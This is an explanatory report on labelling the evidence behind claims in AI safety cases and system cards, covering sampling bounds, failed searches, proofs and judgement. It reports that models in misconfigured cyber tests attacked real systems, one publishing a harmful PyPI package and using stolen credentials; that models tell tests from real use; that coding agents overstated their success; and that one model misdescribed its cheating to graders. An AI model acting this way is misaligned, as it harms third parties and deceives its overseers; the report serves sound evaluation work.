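# How to Mark the Strength of Evidence Behind Each Claim in an AI Safety Argument

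## What a safety claim can rest on

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish arguments that those systems are safe enough to use, and outside organisations publish tests of the systems and reviews of the arguments. One such document may contain dozens of claims, such as that a model refuses nearly all requests for help with weapons, that it could not evade monitoring, or that no one will steal it. Some claims rest on a few hundred test prompts, some on weeks of work by people trying to break the system, a few on a mathematical proof, and many on expert opinion. The kind of support a claim rests on is its basis, which determines what an author may conclude and what would show the conclusion to be wrong.

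### Where safety claims appear

The most formal of these documents is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The method comes from older industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, which ties the argument to "a given application in a given environment". *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to advanced AI. In its scheme, the developer writes the case, and an evaluator such as a regulator or an industry committee assesses it before the developer deploys the system, whether to the public or only inside the company. The developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe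 during a fixed period of use is below a threshold. The paper gives 0.1% as an example.

Evaluation reports are looser in form. A developer usually publishes a new model with a system card, which describes the model's capabilities, the tests and the safeguards, as Anthropic (2026) did for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. A risk report also includes a conclusion about the overall danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, requires reports that weigh the risks of training and deploying its models against the benefits. Outsiders write evaluation reports too. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, wrote its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* under agreements that gave the participating companies no right to approve the text.

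These reports affect what companies release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

An interpretability finding is a claim about what happens inside a model, for example that a certain pattern of activity makes the model refuse a request. Researchers publish such findings in papers, and the findings also inform safety decisions. Anthropic, for example, plans to use interpretability alongside adversarial testing to assess its models' behaviour and tendencies.

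### Three results that sound alike

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model will not give out instructions for a weapon. The report might contain any of these sentences:

- It failed in 0 of 520 tests.
- Skilled testers tried and could not make it fail.
- A proof shows that it cannot fail on these inputs.

A hurried reader could take all of them to mean "it does not fail". They answer different questions.

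A result of "0 of 520" supports a sampling claim, which infers how often something happens from a number of test cases. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that zero failures in 520 independent prompts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174. A failure on the next prompt would change the estimate but not refute the claim. A fault in the sampling would do more damage, for example if many prompts were near-copies of one another, the grader missed some failures, or the prompts did not resemble the requests that the claim is about.

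When skilled testers search for something and fail to find it, the result supports a failed-search claim, meaning a claim that the thing is absent or hard to find. Unlike the draws in a sample, each attempt in a search builds on the last. A tester who meets a refusal rewords the request or tries another language. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as a single trial, and reporting a campaign of a hundred prompts as "0 of 100" would be a mistake. The result shows that people with this much skill, time and access did not find a way through, but it gives no rate. One success by anyone else would disprove the claim that there is nothing to find. The result is also poor evidence if the testers turn out to have been weak or half-hearted, which is why AISI asks for a separate, positive argument that the search was reliable.

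A proof shows that a stated property holds for every case in a stated domain, under stated assumptions. For example, a certificate for an image classifier can show that no change to a given picture smaller than a set size will alter the classifier's answer. Testing can show this only when there are few enough inputs to try them all. A single counterexample inside the domain would mean that the proof contains an error or that an assumption is false. A sound proof can still concern a property that matters little to the people relying on it. AISI noted in 2024 that most frontier developers were not using formal proofs, and that nobody knew whether the approach could scale to their models.

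Which of these is strongest depends on the claim, and it isn't always proof. A proof can make it certain that a filter blocks every sentence on a list of ten thousand forbidden sentences, but a user can get around the filter by changing a word. A random sample of 100,000 real user requests, two of which drew a harmful answer, is much better evidence about ordinary use. If the worry is one determined attacker, a strong team's failed search for a way to get harmful answers may be better evidence than either.

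### Finding a failure and not finding one

A null result is a test or search in which the unwanted behaviour did not appear. Even many null results do not prove that the model cannot fail unless the tests covered every case, whereas one reproduced failure proves that it can.

Kaur expresses this as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under one hypothesis with how probable it is under another. If a test for whether a model can produce a certain harmful output reports a false failure 1% of the time, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model can produce it by about 100. When the output is rare, finding no failure barely changes the odds, because even a capable model would probably not have produced one during the test. Clymer and colleagues call the inputs behind such failures black swans, meaning that they are too rare to appear in the evaluation but common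 enough to turn up once the system is in wide use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Such a model may behave well in every test for reasons that do not carry over to real use.

One failure outweighs any number of clean tests when the question is whether a model can ever fail, but people often wrongly apply this rule to how often it fails. Suppose the question is whether a model fails on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. In Kaur's 520 prompts, the higher rate should produce about five failures and the lower rate two or three. One failure is therefore evidence for the lower rate, by a factor of about seven, and a clean run is stronger evidence for it, by a factor of about fourteen.

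Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases rely too heavily on null results. In their view, the AI literature presents a system as safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it, which no other safety-critical industry would accept. Aircraft engineers do test, but the main evidence for an aircraft's safety is a long series of design decisions that make failure less likely. AI developers may have less of this evidence to offer, because they train large models rather than design them part by part. But they do choose training data and methods, and Feakins and colleagues suggest that they could alter these to limit a model's knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, then cite that decision in the safety case.

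### Judgement as a basis

Much of a real safety case consists instead of judgement claims, which rest on expert opinion or on experience with earlier systems. These claims are often needed to interpret the test results.

In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, Google DeepMind argued that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument has two parts. The first is that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. The company supported the second part with test results from stand-in tasks, but those tests cannot support the first. Six outside reviewers examined the support for the first part in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's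 Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found that the need for situational awareness rested on the label "expert consensus" and two sources that supported only a weaker claim. The premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm rested on a short paragraph, which they judged to be "an intuitive analogy".

The reviewers then looked for known counterexamples, since these most readily overturn a judgement. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent erroneous orders for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Neither incident required stealth. The CrowdStrike case is the stronger counterexample, because Knight's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the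 financial threshold for severe harm.

A claim that rests on judgement can also appear to rest on sampling. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR, the argument rested primarily on a survey of 16 members of Anthropic's staff. The survey sampled opinions, so the claim still depends on how well those 16 people judged the models.

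Choosing which dangers a safety case considers also takes judgement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic found its February report had overlooked a source of risk, the human feedback platforms where contractors converse with its models. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but it changed its February verdict from "very low" to "low" and said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed.

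### Truth, likelihood and support

A reader can ask whether the claim "the risk that this model will help someone build a weapon is very low" is true, how likely the harm it describes is, and how well the evidence supports the claim. People who write or criticize reports often confuse these three questions.

A reviewer can accept a safety claim and still find the evidence offered for it inadequate. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report and agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this and that, on that evidence alone, it would likely have disagreed. METR based its agreement on its own later evaluations and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In a separate review, of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again accepted the conclusion but called several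 of the supporting claims weak. Its confidence came partly from a null result, the absence of a major incident during the weeks the model had already been in public use.

Likelihood and support are harder to keep apart. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's August 2026 verdict on misalignment, the danger that its models act against its intentions. Anthropic's claims supported a risk of "very low", but it settled on "low" "due to increased uncertainty". This is a sensible guide to action, and thezvi agrees with it. But someone who sees only "low" cannot tell whether the harm became more likely or the evidence became weaker. The difference matters because new evidence can affect two equal estimates differently, even if probability is a degree of belief and weaker evidence simply makes it less extreme. A 1% estimate from ten thousand cases will survive a surprising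 result next week, but one from a hunch may not.

### Scope and overclaim

The scope of a claim is the system version, inputs, conditions and threat that it covers. Authors often leave it vague. The Google DeepMind safety case applied to "internal deployment", but its outside reviewers could not tell whether that meant all of Google, which has some 185,000 employees, or whether "AI model" included the tools and memory around the language model. The case also did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply their own definition.

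A claim can have a clear scope that is still wrong for a particular reader. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a trial in which a customer called RobotCorp tried to use Google's safety case as part of its own. Google's claim depended on oversight inside Google, which a customer does not acquire with the model. A claim's scope can also include future models. METR (2025) notes that Anthropic meant its first sabotage report to apply to such models as well, within stated limits. That extension needs its own support, because nobody had tested those models.

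An overclaim is a statement stronger or wider than its evidence supports, whether or not it is true. By METR's account, Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research was an overclaim, even though METR believed the conclusion. The most common form is probably the step from "we observed no harmful outputs" to "the model does not produce harmful outputs". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that interpretability researchers repeatedly describe correlations in causal language. For example, they find that some internal pattern appears when a model refuses a request, and write that the pattern produces the refusal. To support that claim, they would have to change the pattern and see whether the refusals change with it.

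Authors can also understate their evidence. Kaur finds that where a harm occurs on about 1% of prompts, a clean run on AdvBench justifies shifting the odds tenfold towards safety, a stronger claim than any current system card makes.

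## Splitting a safety statement into claims and labelling each

Safety reports usually make several claims together. In the opening summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic includes a paragraph on cyberattacks that does this. Anthropic compares the model's scores with those of earlier models, writes that it saw no sign of a certain dangerous capability, rates the model's safeguards against an older model's, and reports that it has found no critical way around them. These claims rest on different evidence, so doubt about one does not necessarily weaken the others.

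Researchers have proposed several ways to sort such claims but have not settled on one. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides claims into three types and evidence into seven families, and warns that two teams may mean quite different things by "robustness claim". The procedure and template below are this report's own synthesis, not an adopted standard.

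### The procedure

1. Break the statement into single claims. Lee and colleagues define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. If one part of a sentence could be false while the rest stayed true, that part is a separate claim.

2. State the scope of each claim: the system, inputs, conditions and threat. The system means the exact version, with or without its safeguards. Anthropic tested how Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent, which acts on a computer as well as answering questions, without the extra safeguards it applies in production. For one of these tests, on influence campaigns, it used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. Customers get neither of these systems.

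3. Decide whether the claim states a rate, an absence or a universal. A rate is how often something happens or how likely it is. An absence means that something does not exist, and a universal holds for every case in some domain. The wording can mislead. "Rarely refuses harmless requests" is a rate without a number, while "no evidence of a flaw" sounds like an absence but strictly describes only what the author knows.

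4. Find the evidence that the author cites. This usually means following the claim from the summary into the body of the report. Summaries leave out most numbers to stay short, so a number is missing only if the body lacks it too.

5. Name the basis. The way someone produced the evidence decides this, whatever the wording.

6. Record the numbers and assumptions. A sampling claim needs the number of cases, the number of failures and how the author chose the cases. For a failed search, record who searched, for how long and with what access (null results need some further fields). A proof needs its domain and premises. For a judgement, record who made it, what they considered and what result would change their minds. In every case, add the linking assumption, the premise that carries the result from the test to real use.

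7. Write the strongest sentence that the record allows. Sometimes this means cutting a claim back, and sometimes it means adding a number that makes it stronger. The sentence normally names the version tested and uses the past tense, so "refuses" becomes "refused".

### The template

A label holds the results of these steps in eight short lines:

- Claim: one claim, close to the author's words
- Scope: system version, inputs, conditions (and how someone checked them), threat
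- Form: rate, absence or universal
- Evidence: the test, search, proof or opinion that the author cites
- Basis: sampling, failed search, constructive guarantee or judgement
- Numbers: the figures that this basis requires
- Assumptions: what has to be true for the evidence to support the claim
- Supported sentence: the strongest wording that the lines above allow

### Four claims from the Opus 5.5 summary

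The examples below come from the summary of the Opus 5.5 card. Capital letters stand for figures that a labeller would copy from the card's body or, if the body doesn't give them, mark as "not reported".

Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 matched or beat two earlier models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, on every cyber evaluation in the card.

- Claim: Opus 5.5 does at least as well as both earlier models on all reported cyber evaluations
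- Scope: the tested version of each model; Anthropic's internal tasks; skill at cyberattacks
- Form: universal, over a list of K evaluations
- Evidence: the three models' scores on each evaluation
- Basis: sampling
- Numbers: K; tasks and attempts per evaluation; margins of error
- Assumptions: all the models had the same tools, time and number of attempts
- Supported sentence: "On each of the K cyber evaluations in this card, Opus 5.5 scored at least as high as Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5."

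The list of evaluations is finite, so anyone can check the universal claim line by line. But each score comes from a limited number of attempts and tasks, and a second run could reverse a narrow lead. The word "scored" limits the claim to the results already obtained. The claim also covers only the evaluations that Anthropic chose to report. The card for Mythos 5.1 included four evaluations of cyber capability, which is too few to support a general claim that one model is better at hacking than another.

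Anthropic's next claim, "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities," is harder to label because it would be true even if nobody had looked. Its value as evidence depends on whether any of the tests could have revealed such a capability.

- Claim: there is no indication that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities
- Scope: Opus 5.5, with or without safeguards; a stated meaning of "novel"; cyberattack
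- Form: absence
- Evidence: any tasks that required a new method of attack
- Basis: failed search if the body describes such tasks, otherwise judgement
- Numbers: N tasks; attempts and computing budget for each
- Assumptions: the model tried its best, and the graders would have recognised a new method
- Supported sentence: "In N tasks that called for a new method of attack, Opus 5.5 did not produce one." Without such tasks: "Our staff reviewed the cyber results and judge it unlikely that Opus 5.5 can develop new methods of attack."

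A jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards by prompting it in an unusual way. Anthropic writes, "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak."

- Claim: Anthropic has found no critical-severity jailbreak
- Scope: Opus 5.5 with its cyber safeguards as set at launch; a stated version of the severity scale; misuse for cyberattack
- Form: absence
- Evidence: attempts by staff and outsiders to get past the safeguards
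- Basis: failed search
- Numbers: T testers; H hours; their access and skill; dates
- Assumptions: the testers were about as capable as the attackers who matter
- Supported sentence: "T testers spent H hours trying to get past the launch version of the safeguards and found no jailbreak that we rate as critical."

Two scope details, the severity scale and the safeguards, are easy to overlook, and both may change. Anthropic has described its proposed framework for rating jailbreaks as an early draft. It has also temporarily set a wider safety margin for Opus 5.5 while it works to reduce false alarms from its classifiers, the separate AI systems that block dangerous exchanges. Once it narrows the margin, the search result will apply to a system that is no longer in use.

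Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, contained almost the same sentence about Fable 5.1. A developer could write those words after a week of testing or after several months, and only the numbers in the label would show which.

The last example is the overall verdict. Anthropic writes that its assessment "remains that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low" and refers the reader to its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026.

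- Claim: the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low
- Scope: Opus 5.5, in use inside Anthropic and by customers
- Form: rate, given as a word
- Evidence: the August risk report and the alignment tests of Opus 5.5
- Basis: judgement
- Numbers: the range of probabilities that "low" covers; who decided; what result would change the verdict
- Assumptions: the report's reasoning about the models it covers also applies to Opus 5.5
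- Supported sentence: "We judge this risk to be low. We rely on our August risk report, and our tests of Opus 5.5 did not lead us to change its verdict."

Some of the evidence behind this judgement comes from sampling. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on an automated audit of behaviour in simulated scenarios. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, puts the number of scenarios at roughly 2,000. The audit can support the claim that Opus 5.5 misbehaved less than earlier models in those scenarios, but estimating the probability of a catastrophe from that result takes judgement. There is good reason to be careful with that estimate, because after Anthropic's models attacked real computer systems during tests, the company wrote that its audits before release had given it no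 warning of misalignment that severe.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively accepted the same "low" verdict for a later model. But he described the company's risk assessments of successive models as "a function of vibes", and he wanted to know what score on biological weapons would have triggered the next threshold. If the label included that score, an outsider could see when the verdict should change.

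### Harder cases

Some claims rest on both internal and external evidence. On AI research, Anthropic writes that its internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with its determination. METR (2026), the external tester, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and ran five tasks. It asked whether the model would "dramatically" accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

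The internal measures support a sampling claim about pace over some period. METR also ran tests, but it had to judge what five tasks imply about a whole company's research. Lee and colleagues consider overlap between kinds of evidence normal, but each piece of evidence should have its own label so that one does not obscure a flaw in the other. The supported sentence might be: "Our measures show no sustained doubling. METR's preliminary evaluation, on five tasks, was consistent with this but did not test it against our threshold." METR's label should also record that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it, because this affects how independent METR's evidence is.

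Other claims rest on evidence about an earlier model. The risk verdict in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, relies partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had rated the misalignment risk from Fable 5 very low, and it found Opus 5 no more capable overall, with no new worrying traits. Within six weeks, after the attacks on real systems came to light, Anthropic had raised the Fable 5 rating to "low". One of the models involved in the attacks was Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with looser safeguards. If the Opus 5 verdict had carried a label naming Fable 5 as its source, readers would have known to recheck the verdict.

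In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI is more explicit about using one model's results as evidence for another. It treats GPT-5.5's results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, because Pro is the same underlying model in a setting that runs more computation in parallel. Where OpenAI thinks the setting could affect the risk or the safeguards needed, it tests Pro separately. A one-line label can record the model tested, how it differs from the model in the claim, and why the difference should not matter for this threat.

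Retesting the new model on the points that decided the old model's verdict reduces the need to rely on that verdict. Anthropic did some of this when it judged that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2, its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. It reports that the model did not improve on "several" of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. A claim based on this report has to keep the word "several", since the model may have improved on the other weaknesses.

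A certificate can also depend on a sample. In randomized smoothing, a program adds random noise to many copies of a picture, and an image classifier labels each copy. A new, "smoothed" classifier outputs the most common label. A theorem then gives a distance within which no change to the picture can alter that label. The theorem is exact, but one of its inputs is the share of all possible noisy copies that would get that label, which the program can only estimate. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the true share is at least 99.993%, at 99.9% confidence.

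The claim is universal and rests on a constructive guarantee, which in turn relies on a sampling claim, so the label needs both the theorem's assumptions and the confidence level. The supported sentence begins "With 99.9% confidence, no change smaller than R …" and refers to the smoothed classifier, because the guarantee does not cover the original one. The confidence level matters more when there are many certificates. Someone who certifies 1,000 pictures this way should allow for about one false certificate.

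### How someone checked the conditions

Writers can easily copy a test's conditions from its plan, but the test may not have run as planned. In 2026, for example, Anthropic discovered that some of its cybersecurity evaluations had not run under the intended conditions. The template therefore includes a question about how the conditions were checked.

These evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden text. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access. But according to Anthropic, a misconfiguration had left internet access on, and in four incidents its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In the incident that most concerns Anthropic, Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, a public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials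 from one of them to get into a security company's database.

A label for one of these exercises might have read "Conditions: no internet access". That would have matched the instructions, but the network did allow internet access. The difference affects what the results can show, because a model that can reach the internet may solve an exercise with help it wouldn't have in a closed test. The label "No internet access (stated in the prompt; connection not tested)" would have shown readers that the condition was unverified.

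Finding the affected runs raised the same difficulty. In July Anthropic reported three incidents, involving six runs, among the 141,006 runs it had reviewed (figures quoted in Willison, 2026). It had reviewed the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August it found more connected runs that this search had missed, including the fourth incident. This disproved the claim "there were three incidents" but not the claim "we found three incidents in the runs we reviewed". The July figures also could not give a reliable failure rate for connected runs (six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500), because the list of connected runs was uncertain.

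Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The model's beliefs can also be a condition, and they are harder to check than a network connection. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation. Anthropic based this on the model's written reasoning, and later said that this evidence alone did not justify such a strong claim. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, with edits that made it clearer that the target was real, the model's behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

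This uncertainty also affects the tests of newer models. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to the real world, and a label on the 30% figure should mention that the models had first said they were in a simulation.

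Even the word "offline" is ambiguous. OpenAI says that, unless noted otherwise, its system cards describe evaluations that it ran in "an offline setting". In machine learning, "offline" can mean without an internet connection, but it often means away from live users, on a system that may well be connected to the internet. A label should state which meaning applies, because the two require different checks.

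Anthropic can now cite a check on internet access. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for models unexpectedly getting online or aggressively trying to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A label could read "no internet access (live classifier, no alerts)", with a note on what share of actual connections the classifier catches.

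## Claims that rest on sampling

The label for a sampling claim records how many cases someone tested and how many failed. Anyone can use these two numbers to calculate how high the true failure rate could still be, even if no cases failed. The calculation is short, but its assumptions about how the tester chose the cases and graded the answers are harder to justify.

### The upper bound after a clean run

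Suppose a model fails on a share p of all prompts of a certain kind, and a tester draws n of them at random. Each prompt has a 1 − p chance of passing, so the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The answer is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the exact formula gives 0.574% and the shortcut gives 0.577%. For 20 cases the two differ more (13.9% and 15%), so the exact formula is better for small tests.

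"95% confidence" means that if the rate were above 0.57%, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.57%. Calculating that chance also requires an assumption about how likely each rate was before the test.

When there are failures, authors can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is exact for any count. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which a sample would have a 5% chance of containing the observed number of failures or fewer. One failure in 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.91%, and two give 1.2%. These limits are one-sided, and authors should say whether theirs are. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% at each end, which raises the upper limit for 520 prompts with no failures to 0.71%.

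The usual "plus or minus" formula, which relies on the normal curve, wrongly gives a margin of error of zero when there are no failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the normal approximation for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred cases.

A test can easily miss a rare failure. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the same arithmetic gives a 59% chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of seeing no failures in 520 prompts. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence takes 2,995 prompts with no failures, and the largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

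### How far a clean run should shift belief

Kaur measures how much a clean run should change someone's mind with the likelihood ratio between an unacceptable failure rate p and an acceptable rate of p/2. After n clean prompts, the ratio is [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ. For 520 prompts and a p of 0.1%, it is 0.77, so someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would now put the chance of the higher one at 44% instead of 50%. At a p of 1%, the same run would shift the odds far more, by a factor of about 14.

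Kaur concludes that benchmarks work well for common failures but hardly at all for very rare ones. She calculates that if the unacceptable failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot halve the odds that the model's rate is unacceptable.

This pessimism could come partly from comparing two models that behave much alike, one that fails on 0.1% of prompts and one that fails on 0.05%. If the alternative is a model that never fails, the likelihood ratio becomes (1 − p)ⁿ, the same expression as in the upper bound. The table shows how many clean prompts each standard requires.

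| Unacceptable rate | Exclude it at 95% confidence | Shift the odds tenfold towards half that rate | Shift the odds tenfold towards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 2,302 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 23,025 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 230,258 |

Kaur's conclusion about rare failures does not depend much on her choice of comparison. Comparing a failure rate p with zero instead of with half of p only halves the number of prompts needed, whereas each tenfold drop in p multiplies that number by ten. A closer comparison would require more prompts, since telling p from 90% of p takes about ten times as many as telling p from zero.

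Which comparison to use depends on the decision. If the developer would release a model that failed half as often as the limit allows, half the limit is the right alternative. If the developer would accept only a rate far below the limit, zero is a good approximation.

Kaur's conclusion depends more on her ceiling of 100,000 prompts, which is an assumption about budgets. Some developers already exceed it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes an OpenAI project that generated and graded answers to more than 200,000 real conversations for a single measurement.

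How large a shift someone needs depends on the stakes. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator needs a hundredfold shift, which takes 915 clean prompts when the unacceptable rate is 1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

### Bounding one model and comparing two

Showing that a model is safer than the last one requires far more data than showing that it fails on less than 1% of prompts. For the second claim, 299 prompts with no failures are enough. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% failure rate. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23%.

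Suppose the old model failed on three of 520 prompts and the new one on none. If both were equally prone to fail, all three failures would occur in the old model by chance about one time in eight. The author can report an upper bound on the new model's failure rate but has little basis for claiming an improvement. If the count were five to none, chance would produce that split only one time in 32. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing the answers pair by pair often helps, because differences in prompt difficulty then cancel out.

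Comparing several models on many tests can also produce false positives. Twenty comparisons between models that don't actually differ will, on average, produce one "significant" difference at the 5% level. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this by counting every pairwise comparison, including those the author might prefer to leave out.

### Prompts that resemble one another

All these figures assume that each prompt is an independent draw. But test authors often generate prompts from a few dozen templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse another. The standard correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With a ρ of 0.1, 520 prompts carry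 about as much information as 274 independent ones if each template has ten prompts, and about as much as 153 if each has 25.

When some prompts fail, researchers can estimate the effect of clustering from the results. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that widens the margin of error when scores within a cluster move together. *evalci* accounts for clustering by resampling whole clusters instead of single answers. Such methods need a fair number of clusters, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 as the usual minimum.

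Neither method works after a clean run, because every score is identical and both methods give an error of zero. The author has to get ρ from another source, such as an earlier model that failed on some of the same prompts.

Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, which would give an upper bound of 1.09% in the first example. She recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each template have its own failure rate. With 52 templates of ten prompts and a ρ of 0.1, this model gives an upper bound of 0.82%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* supports this choice. Of the methods it compared on clustered questions, only a Bayesian version of such a model produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should.

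An author who does not know ρ can assume the worst and count each template as a single case. If there are no failures in 52 cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5.6%, about ten times the bound for 520 independent prompts.

### What counts as one case

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 is a clear example of a related difficulty, which Kaur analyses. Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts and reported four on which its answer scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an exact two-sided 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

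Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The share of responses that are harmful matters more to users than the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response, and the two can differ. Anthropic did not publish the number of harmful responses. If one was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts produced between 4 and 20, an observed rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. According to the card, about half of the sampled responses to one flagged prompt were affected.

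It would be wrong to calculate an interval from 4 in 1,640 even if the four were responses, because five answers to one prompt are a cluster. Asking each prompt several times is still worthwhile because it can reveal failures that a single answer would miss. The author has to count failures and cases in the same unit and name that unit.

Agents offer more units to choose from, such as actions, tasks and sessions. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions and found that coding agents severely overstated their success in about 2% of them. The rate per action would be much lower, because a session can contain hundreds of actions. For a developer who runs several sessions a day, the chance of encountering this at least once in a month would be much higher.

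### Errors by graders

Evaluators with thousands of answers to check usually have another AI model mark each one as harmful or harmless, and the upper bound has to allow for failures that this grader misses. If the grader catches a share s of real failures, a clean run limits p × s rather than the failure rate p, so the author has to divide the bound by s. The upper bound from 520 clean results is 1.15% instead of 0.57% if the grader catches half of all failures.

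Researchers can measure s by giving the grader answers that people already know to be harmful. The result is another sampling claim, with its own uncertainty. A grader that catches all of 20 known failures could still miss up to 13.9% of failures in general. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports false positives in the same way. Its automated evaluator raised no false signals on 20 components in a control set where there was nothing to find. The paper gives the 13.9% limit and rejects the reading that "the evaluator has no false positives".

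False alarms distort a measured failure rate most when real failures are rare. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 answers, and the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. In 100,000 answers there will be about 10 real failures and 100 false alarms, so the raw count would make the failure rate look about 11 times higher than it is. People therefore check the flagged answers by hand, but they rarely check a sample of the unflagged ones, where the missed failures are.

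Checking by hand can also go wrong. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes skimming runs that a grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model. The model's explanations made the flags look like bugs in the grader. Closer inspection showed that the flags were right, and that the numbers the model gave when describing its solutions differed from those in its code.

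### What to report with a null result

Kaur proposes a 22-row template for reporting a null result. The shorter version below keeps the fields that most affect the conclusion and adds one for the grader. The example is invented.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and threat | The unwanted behaviour and who would exploit it | Phishing emails for a scammer without special skills |
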